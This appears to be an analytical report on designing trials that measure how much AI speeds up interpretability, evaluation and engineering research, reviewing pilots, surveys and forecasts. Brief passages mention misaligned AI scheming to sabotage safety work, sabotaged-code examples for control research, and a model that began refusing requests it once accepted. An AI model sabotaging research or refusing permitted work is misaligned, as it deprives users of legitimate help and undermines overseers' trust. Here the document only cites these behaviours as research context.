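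Artificial tasks probably don't exaggerate AI's effect equally in all categories, so they can distort comparisons between categories. In an invented example, a real engineering task takes 1 hour of deciding what to do and 7 hours of doing it, while a real interpretability task takes 4 hours of each. AI halves the time spent doing the work but doesn't change the time spent deciding. The ratios of time with AI to time without it are then 0.56 for engineering and 0.75 for interpretability, which differ by a factor of 1.33. If written instructions specify what to do in both categories, only the doing remains, so both ratios are 0.5 and the categories no longer differ.

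### The AI Security Institute's workplace pilot

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried this approach on general office work. Its paper *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot with 500 participants from the recruitment platform Prolific. The researchers used O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into common activities and sorts these into four groups. From each group, they took the activity that occurs in the most occupations. They then worked with outside experts to design one task for each activity. The tasks required no specialist knowledge.

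They randomly assigned the four tasks across the participants, and then randomly assigned participants to work with or without a leading language model from early 2025. AISI does not say whether it balanced the two arms within each task. AI graders scored the answers against a guide for each task, and people checked a subset. The outcomes were quality, time and points per minute, which is the score divided by the time:

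| Activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | not significant | not significant |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices and parts | +23% | not significant | not significant |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | not significant | −42% | +102% |
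| All four together | +25% | not significant | +61% |

AISI reads this as a sign of AI's uneven abilities. Three of the tasks consisted of closed questions, while the planning task required an open-ended proposal, which AI still does less well. That may be true, but AISI marks each result as significant or not and reports no test of whether the effects differ between activities.

Some of the apparent differences in the published figures seem small. AISI estimated the effects on a log scale, so if all three outcomes come from the same answers, the effect on quality is the effect on points per minute multiplied by the time ratio. For the interpreting task that is 2.02 × 0.58 = 1.17, a gain of 17%. The table lists this gain as not significant and gains of 22% and 23% as significant.

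The same arithmetic gives a time ratio of 1.25/1.61 = 0.78 for all four tasks together. If each of the 500 people did one task, an effect this large could miss significance only if the standard deviation of log times was at least 1.4, more than twice the 0.62 inferred from METR's first trial. That much variation is plausible for strangers recruited online, who work at very different speeds and gave no forecasts. It would have left the pilot, with 125 people per task, only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference between a 42% cut in time on one activity and no change on another. AISI calls the results preliminary because of the sample size.

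Each activity also had only one task, a problem that more participants would not solve. If AI's effect varies from task to task as much as in the earlier example with eight fixed tasks per category, even a trial with unlimited participants could not reliably detect a category difference below 3.3.

Noisier grading may also have made any real gain in quality harder to detect on the open-ended planning task. AISI measured agreement between human and AI graders with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the three closed tasks and 0.69 for the planning task. Interpretability tasks would probably have the same problem, because experts can disagree about whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right.

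The pilot does show why a trial of several categories should measure quality as well as time. On the monitoring and drafting tasks, AI improved the answers without a detectable change in time, so timing alone would have suggested that AI made little difference. AISI's combined measure assumes that every extra minute adds the same amount of quality, so 10 points in 5 minutes count the same as 20 points in 10. This assumption suits office tasks better than research, where half an explanation may be useless.

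### Three kinds of design task for everyone

A trial at the design software company Figma handled quality differently, by stopping the clock only when the work met a fixed standard. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written requests into designs. All four authors work for Figma, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

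The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to work with Figma Make and half without it. Everyone attempted the same three tasks on a mock social media app: converting a screen to dark mode, adding an option to a menu, and making a comment panel open with a click. A moderator compared each result with a reference image before stopping the timer.

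AI cut completion time by 32% for the comment panel and 27% for the menu. The 4.5% cut for dark mode was not significant. Stewart and colleagues found that AI helped product managers more than designers, but their main analysis does not test whether its effect differed between kinds of task. In a rough calculation from their estimates, the ratio of completion time with AI to completion time without it was 1.4 times as high for dark mode as for the comment panel, with an interval from about 1.1 to 1.8 if the two estimates are independent. The same people did both tasks, so the true interval is probably narrower.

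The difference is thus probably more than chance, but it could have causes other than the kind of task. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the comment panel last. People in the AI arm had only a five-minute introduction to the tool, and most of the product managers had never used Figma's AI features, so some of the rising benefit could come from practice. Randomizing the order would have separated the two explanations.

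The times also cover only completed tasks, and AI raised the completion rate for the comment panel by 20 percentage points overall and by 38 points among product managers. The finishers without AI were presumably more skilled on average, because the finishers with AI included weaker participants who would otherwise have failed. The 32% is therefore more likely to understate AI's help than to overstate it. This bias should be small on the other two tasks, where AI barely changed completion rates.

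Time savings depended on the participant's profession as well as the task. Designers saved significant time only on the comment panel, while product managers also saved time on the menu. Because everyone did all three tasks, this difference doesn't distort the comparison between tasks.

### Many task outcomes in one trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, faced a harder version of the problem because their trial had five tasks and a low success rate. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on the tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. They pre-registered the trial, and the judges did not know who had used AI. They randomized participants separately within the morning and afternoon groups, but only because the two arms needed separate rooms.

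The trial's one primary endpoint was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but this estimate is very imprecise because there were only nine successes, and its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, which would have given the trial 90% power. With the rates they observed, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%. But one task was much easier than expected. Organisers who write their own tasks risk misjudging difficulty in every category. If the interpretability tasks are so hard that almost nobody finishes them, the trial cannot show a benefit from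 AI there, and AI will seem to help more with engineering. Piloting each category would reveal the worst cases.

The secondary outcomes were success on each of four tasks. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests because, they argued, each task reflects a distinct skill. This is reasonable for a reader who cares about one particular task. For a reader looking for any task on which AI helps, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The strongest result was a success rate of 68.8% with AI against 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the p-value was 0.025, which would still miss the 0.0125 threshold that Holm's correction sets for the smallest of four p-values.

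After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which pulls each task's estimate towards the average. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The pooled estimate changed little under other models, but the estimates for individual tasks did change. Pooling therefore worked better for estimating whether AI helps on average than for estimating how the tasks differ, which is what a comparison of categories needs.

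They got more information by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps and recording how far each participant got. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but these results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A model that accounted for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The analysis was exploratory, but recording partial progress would be useful for research tasks that many people won't finish.

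Hong and colleagues also warn that their results for single tasks don't cleanly isolate AI's effect. Participants could choose which of the available tasks to work on, and some tasks opened only after success on another. Suppose AI raises the success rate on the first task from 50% to 70% but has no effect on the second, where 40% of those who reach it succeed. Then 20% of all participants without AI and 28% of those with it will succeed at the second task, and AI will seem to make success there 1.4 times as likely. The same thing would happen in a trial of AI research if participants had to build a data pipeline before starting the interpretability task that uses it. Giving everyone a finished pipeline for the second task avoids this.

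Some tasks also became available weeks after others, and participants received new models as companies released them. Participants therefore had better AI for later tasks. A trial can keep this from biasing the comparison between categories by mixing the categories within each batch.

### How often studies test the kind of task

Studies of programmers in general seldom test whether AI's effects depend on the kind of task. The studies that Maier and colleagues combined disagreed far more than chance would explain, so they tested six characteristics that might predict the size of the effect: the setting, the AI tool, the programming language, the participants' experience, whether the study was randomized, and whether it compared people, repositories or the same person's work. Only the setting was significant, and it accounted for about 36% of the variation. They did not test task type or complexity,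 and they recommend that future studies separate the effect of task type from that of expertise.

Adding task type to their analysis would have helped only a little, because 16 estimates are enough to detect only large differences between task types. It would also have compared separate studies, which has the same drawbacks as comparing METR's two trials.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 27 papers that explicitly examine how AI coding assistants affect productivity, and lists every factor the papers discussed as a possible influence on the results. Twelve of the papers discussed none, and the typical paper discussed one. Of the 44 factors, 21 came from Becker and colleagues' trial. Six papers discussed developer experience, and four discussed the complexity of the task or project. The review counted papers that discussed a factor, so even fewer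 may have tested whether AI's effect depends on complexity.

Three studies in the review linked greater complexity to smaller gains, but in the Figma trial AI saved the most time on the most complex task. These findings may not conflict, since complexity can mean a large codebase with many hidden constraints or many steps in a small, self-contained file. Researchers who want to explain a difference between categories by complexity should specify beforehand which meaning they intend and have raters score it before assignment.

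The measures vary as much as the tasks. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes across a broader set of 45 papers. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Someone who compared a survey of interpretability researchers with a timed trial of engineers could mistake this difference in method for a difference between the two kinds of work.

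### What sixteen experts recommend

Most of the difficulties that Paskov and colleagues heard about from their 16 interviewees apply to any trial of AI assistance, but several, including defining the control condition, get worse with more than one category. AI is built into so many tools that it is hard to say what working without it means. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants. A trial of AI research would need a separate rule for each category on which tools the no-AI arm may use. Evaluation researchers, for example, often use AI models to grade answers, as AISI did in its pilot. Banning AI graders in the no-AI arm would make evaluation look like the category that gains most, while allowing them would leave some of AI's help in both arms.

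Differences in skill with AI could also affect the comparison. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of practice. If interpretability researchers have used AI agents less than engineers have, part of any gap in speedup between the two groups may close as the researchers learn. The experts suggested training all participants before the trial, measuring their skill, or stratifying by earlier experience with AI. Training is the simplest option, but after Hong and colleagues gave their participants four hours of it, 40% of the AI arm still never uploaded an image for the models to analyse.

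The interviewees had also seen AI systems change without notice. One found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, although its name was the same. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. AI companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. A company that ran a trial on its own staff could keep the version fixed more easily, since it controls the models.

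Participants can't be blinded to whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try, but graders can be blinded, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. In a trial with several categories of task, using the same blinded grading procedure for all of them would help, because engineers may be more enthusiastic about AI than other participants.

The experts also proposed that organisations share the cost of writing tasks, and that they test trial designs cheaply by having AI agents attempt the tasks first. Agents could reveal unclear instructions or loopholes in the scoring, but they may not work the way people do, so their times can't be used to predict how long participants will need. Another proposal was to use the gradual release of new tools as an experiment. A company that can't give everyone a new research agent at once could draw lots separately among its interpretability,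 evaluation and engineering staff to decide who gets it first. People would be less likely to refuse to take part, because nobody would lose a tool they already had. The trial would measure only what the new agent adds to the older ones.

### The nearest approach to a trial of AI research

No published trial appears to have randomized interpretability, evaluation and machine-learning engineering tasks in separate strata. METR's fixed-task pilot is the closest in subject, but it used a single real AI research task and gave AI to everyone. Among the trials described here, Stewart and colleagues' is the closest in design. It chose three kinds of task in advance, had everyone attempt all of them, and compared working with and without AI. However, it studied product design and stratified by profession rather than by kind of task.

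Researchers could adapt the Figma design to AI research with little change. Suppose 100 people each do one task from every category, half of them with AI. Assume that log completion time has a residual standard deviation of 0.62, and that AI's effect on it varies between tasks of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one task per category, the trial can reliably detect a difference between two categories only if their speedups differ by a factor of at least 3.6. If the organisers write 20 tasks per category and draw each person's tasks at random, that factor falls to about 1.75 with no extra participants.

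Writing, testing and grading 60 research tasks would take a lot of skilled work. According to a METR post, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The post describes talent, especially for operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. In a trial of AI research, participants may be the hardest people to find, since few researchers can do competent work in interpretability, evaluation and engineering alike.

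## What surveys, interviews and forecasts say about category differences

Without a trial that randomizes interpretability, evaluation and engineering tasks separately, expectations that AI will speed up one kind of work more than another rest on judgement. Most published judgements are that engineering will speed up the most. Several of them draw on one another, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

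### Which research people expect AI to speed up first

Most forecasts treat AI research as a single activity. An exception is *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post predicts that most areas of capabilities research will see a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety research do. With a tenfold speedup, a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten at today's pace. The post doesn't predict when these speedups will happen.

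The author scored ten research areas, five of each kind, from 1 to 10 on seven factors. High scores mean that AI can speed up the area more easily. The averages for each kind of research are calculated from the author's scores:

| Factor | Weight | A high score means that | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | People can easily tell whether the work succeeded | 3.4 | 7.5 |
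| Compute or labour | 2.5 | Progress depends more on labour than on computing power | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Insight or engineering | 1.5 | The work is mostly routine or engineering | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Task length | 1.0 | Tasks are short | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | AI companies want to automate the area | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | A misaligned AI is unlikely to sabotage the work | 1.2 | 8.6 |
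| Data availability | 0.2 | Many papers and much code exist to train on | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The two most heavily weighted factors almost cancel out. If feedback quality had no weight, safety and capabilities research would have nearly the same overall score, so the forecast depends on whether clear feedback matters as much as the author thinks.

The next table gives the overall score for each area, and what it would be without the compute factor:

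| Research area | Kind | Forecast's score | Without the compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capabilities | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 | 7.84 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 5.93 | 5.23 |
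| AI control (safeguards that work even if a model resists them) | Safety | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | Safety | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 | 1.60 |

Among the safety areas, the author expects evaluations and control to be the easiest to speed up, because they involve a fair amount of engineering and companies have some interest in them. The author expects alignment theory to be the hardest, because it relies on insight and progress is hard to verify.

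A shortage of computing power slows a field's progress but hardly affects the hands-on time that a trial measures. If AI helps an engineer write a new training method in one day instead of four, the time ratio is 0.25, even if the chips to run it aren't available for another month. Removing the compute factor widens the gap between the average capabilities and safety scores from 1.2 to 3.2. A trial could therefore find a large category difference in completion times while the two fields progress at similar rates.

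The scores only give an order, so a gap between 7 and 5 could correspond to a category difference of 1.1 or 3. The author spent about a week on the forecast, skimmed papers from each area, and averaged their own ratings with those from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving their own more weight. The author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

One commenter objected that the result depended on the risk of scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers. The author replied that removing this factor doesn't change the conclusion, which is right, since the gap only falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The commenter's better objection was that once models can do tasks that take a week, finding out whether a new model is better will also take a long time, unless researchers find a quick proxy. Feedback on capabilities research would then get worse as models improve. Efficiency work would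 avoid this problem because it holds the model's abilities constant. If the commenter is right, interpretability could catch up with some capabilities research and still lag behind the engineering that makes training cheaper.

Another commenter pointed out that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research, and that the research areas it covers all belong to the current approach to large language models. The author accepted that the forecast would matter much less if progress came from a different approach. This objection has less force for a trial, which would take its engineering tasks from current work. A third commenter suggested that it also matters whether an area can use many mediocre results. Hundreds of crude examples of sabotaged code can help control research, while hundreds of mediocre ideas for pre-training probably help nobody.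 The author agreed and thought that many mediocre results would also help dangerous capability evaluations.

The forecast's emphasis on feedback comes partly from Carlsmith, who in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. The forecast also cites Hobbhahn, who expects evaluations to be easier to automate than interpretability work that relies on insight.

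It also draws on Owen's 2024 interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and to do less for forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how large the effect would be. Two thought that within five years agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. One pessimist called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

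Owen's more detailed ranking has held up fairly well. He listed monitoring training runs among the easier tasks to automate and found it unclear how far AI could automate organising large training runs or making systems more efficient. OpenAI's 2026 figures, described earlier, have a similar order, with monitoring well ahead of the other tasks.

The interviewees' view that ideas would be hard to automate now looks less likely to be right. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in research sessions with the ones people had chosen. The best model chose better than the person 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is a narrower task than choosing the problem, which Anthropic still considers a human strength.

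### How much estimates vary within interpretability

An interpretability researcher who works on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a model's weights into understandable parts, once believed that speeding up safety research tenfold would require dangerously capable AI. The researcher later changed position, reasoning that people waste a great deal of thought on chores between having an idea and seeing a result, and that moderately capable agents could do them. After 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools but not models, the researcher expected the work to go 3 to 5 times as fast as a year earlier. Slightly more capable models might bring the speedup to tenfold.

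Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate for better tools to between 1.5 and 2, but still thought the original view had underrated AI's help with safety research. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. In a typical week before the move, the team tried small variants of an algorithm, ran tests that took less than an hour and compared fairly concrete numbers. Afterwards, tests took more than three hours, the results were harder to interpret, and the team spent more time thinking about which variants made sense.

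The middle of the first range is more than twice the middle of the second. Both estimates are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the speedup within one interpretability project can change by more than the invented category difference of 1.8 between engineering and interpretability. A trial that drew its interpretability tasks from the toy-model period might find no gap with engineering. Before assignment, raters could record how long each task's experiments run and whether it has a clear measure of success, so the analysis can check whether these explain a gap.

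The estimate fell when feedback became slower and less clear, which also supports the forecast's emphasis on feedback. The drop suggests that the researcher's original optimism reflected interpretability work that resembles engineering.

### Speedups that people report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools helped them. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about value, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2.

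METR expected speed to exceed value because of the Cadillac tasks described earlier. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That person can report a speedup of 3.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 30) even if AI didn't speed up anything else. If engineers have more such side projects than interpretability researchers do, a survey of speed would exaggerate the difference in value between the two groups.

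METR's sample covers several occupations, but its published comparisons are by other characteristics. Respondents reported larger gains in value if they used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups. METR also asked how people divided their time among activities and how heavily they used AI for each. METR suggests that these answers could be used to estimate a plausible range of speedups and check the responses against it, but it has not published speedups by activity.

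A survey of this size could measure a difference in opinion quite precisely. If two thirds of respondents report speedups between 1.2 and 7.4, comparing 87 engineers with 71 researchers could detect a ratio of about 1.5 between the groups' typical answers, while a trial with 82 tasks per category could only detect a ratio of 1.7. But the survey would measure beliefs, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. People with strong views about AI were probably more likely to answer, by an amount that could differ between occupations.

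In METR's 2025 trial, developers put their time ratio at 0.80 when it was 1.19, an error of about 40 percentage points, so they overrated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. The table applies errors of that size to an invented case with true time ratios of 0.6 in engineering and 0.8 in interpretability:

| Error in people's estimates | Reported engineering ratio | Reported interpretability ratio | Reported category difference |
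|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Both groups overrate the speedup by a factor of 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| Both groups report 40 points too much time saved | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Only engineers overrate it, by a factor of 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Only interpretability researchers do, by the same factor | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Even an error that is the same in both groups can distort the comparison if it adds percentage points instead of multiplying the speedup. The 2025 trial covered one kind of work, so it can't show which row applies. Asking the same people about both kinds of work would remove any tendency to exaggerate by the same factor on both, but people may still overrate AI more on one. Interpretability researchers might overrate it because a convincing but wrong explanation of a model's behaviour can go unnoticed for weeks, while broken code often fails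 the same day. Engineers might overrate it because agents produce so much visible output.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup in the survey. Since METR mainly evaluates AI models, this could mean that AI helps less with evaluation. METR suggests that its staff may do different tasks, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. It also suggests that they may have corrected their answers because they know about the 2025 trial, and perhaps over-corrected. METR weakly favors the view that the correction was appropriate, but the survey cannot show which explanation is right. The same problem would affect any survey that compares evaluation researchers, who are likely to know METR's work, with engineers who may not.

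METR also checked the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It recommends that AI companies also ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers. Managers who oversee both engineers and interpretability researchers could at least apply the same standard to both groups.

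### What AI companies measure

Anthropic's index of September 2026 is the best-known attempt by an AI company to measure how much of its research AI performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the taxonomy of research tasks mentioned earlier. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, AI works with little or no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

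Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and says it used its own models to make the ratings, so the records, the raters and the system being rated all came from the same company. The records may also cover engineering, which leaves code and logs, better than interpretability, where much of a researcher's thinking may go unrecorded. A rater could therefore overestimate AI's share of interpretability work.

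The 26% combines all the areas Anthropic measured. Even a separate figure for each category would not give a time ratio. Suppose AI leads two tasks that each used to take an hour: a monitoring task that now needs six minutes of supervision, and an analysis that now needs 50 minutes of checking. Both are at level 4, but their time ratios are 0.1 and 0.83.

Anthropic's division of computing power comes closer to a comparison between kinds of research. Safety work received 6% of research computing power and, Mint reports, about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. If the second amount is part of the first, safety's computing power was about twice as likely as the rest to go to AI-driven work. This is weak evidence against the forecast that safety will lag, because capabilities research includes large training runs that use enormous amounts of computing power whether or not AI planned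 them. The comparison therefore shows little about how much time AI saves people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next). It measures engineering by the share of the company's merged code that Claude writes (over 80%), and research by how often a model chose a better next step (64%). These measures have different units, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Anthropic's strongest model at the time, according to gentic.news. This poll has the same problems as METR's survey.

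METR's outside assessment of Anthropic estimated how much the company's progress as a whole had accelerated. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have helped show which kinds of work are holding the others back.

### Planning a trial from these estimates

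Researchers planning a trial need a rough idea of the effects to expect. The median speedup of 3 in METR's survey corresponds to a time ratio of 0.33. If respondents overestimate the speedup by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the real ratio is about 0.5. For interpretability, the parameter decomposition researcher's revised estimate of 1.5 to 2 corresponds to ratios between 0.5 and 0.67. Comparing that estimate with the survey's uncorrected 3 would give a category difference of a factor of 1.5 to 2, though the numbers come from different people answering different questions. By the earlier calculation, 147 tasks per category would be enough to detect a difference in that range. A company that would act on a gap of 1.25 should still plan for the larger trial needed to detect it, even though these estimates suggest a larger gap.

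The sources are more useful for choosing the primary contrast. The forecast and the views it cites agree that AI helps more with engineering than with work that depends on insight and has unclear feedback. That is enough to make engineering versus interpretability the primary contrast and to predict a category difference above 1. The forecast draws on Owen, Carlsmith and Hobbhahn, so the agreement among the four shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence. A two-sided test is still appropriate, since the parameter decomposition researcher's first estimate shows how the gap could be small or absent.

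It is less clear which category evaluation belongs in. In the forecast, dangerous capability evaluations score only 0.4 higher than interpretability overall, but 7.56 against 4.56 on the engineering factor. Both have poor feedback quality. A small trial would do better to leave evaluation out than to merge it with interpretability, because merging could hide a real difference. Splitting engineering into monitoring, launching and coding would add comparisons that few trials could support, so it makes more sense to record these as labels within one category.

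A trial can also make later surveys more useful. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps with each task in its taxonomy. If the organisers of a trial ask participants to estimate their time savings in each category, they can compare the estimates with the measured times. Suppose participants report a category difference of 1.8 and the trial measures 1.3. Their estimates exaggerate the difference by a factor of about 1.4. A company could apply that correction to cheap surveys until better tools or more experience changed how people misjudge their time savings.
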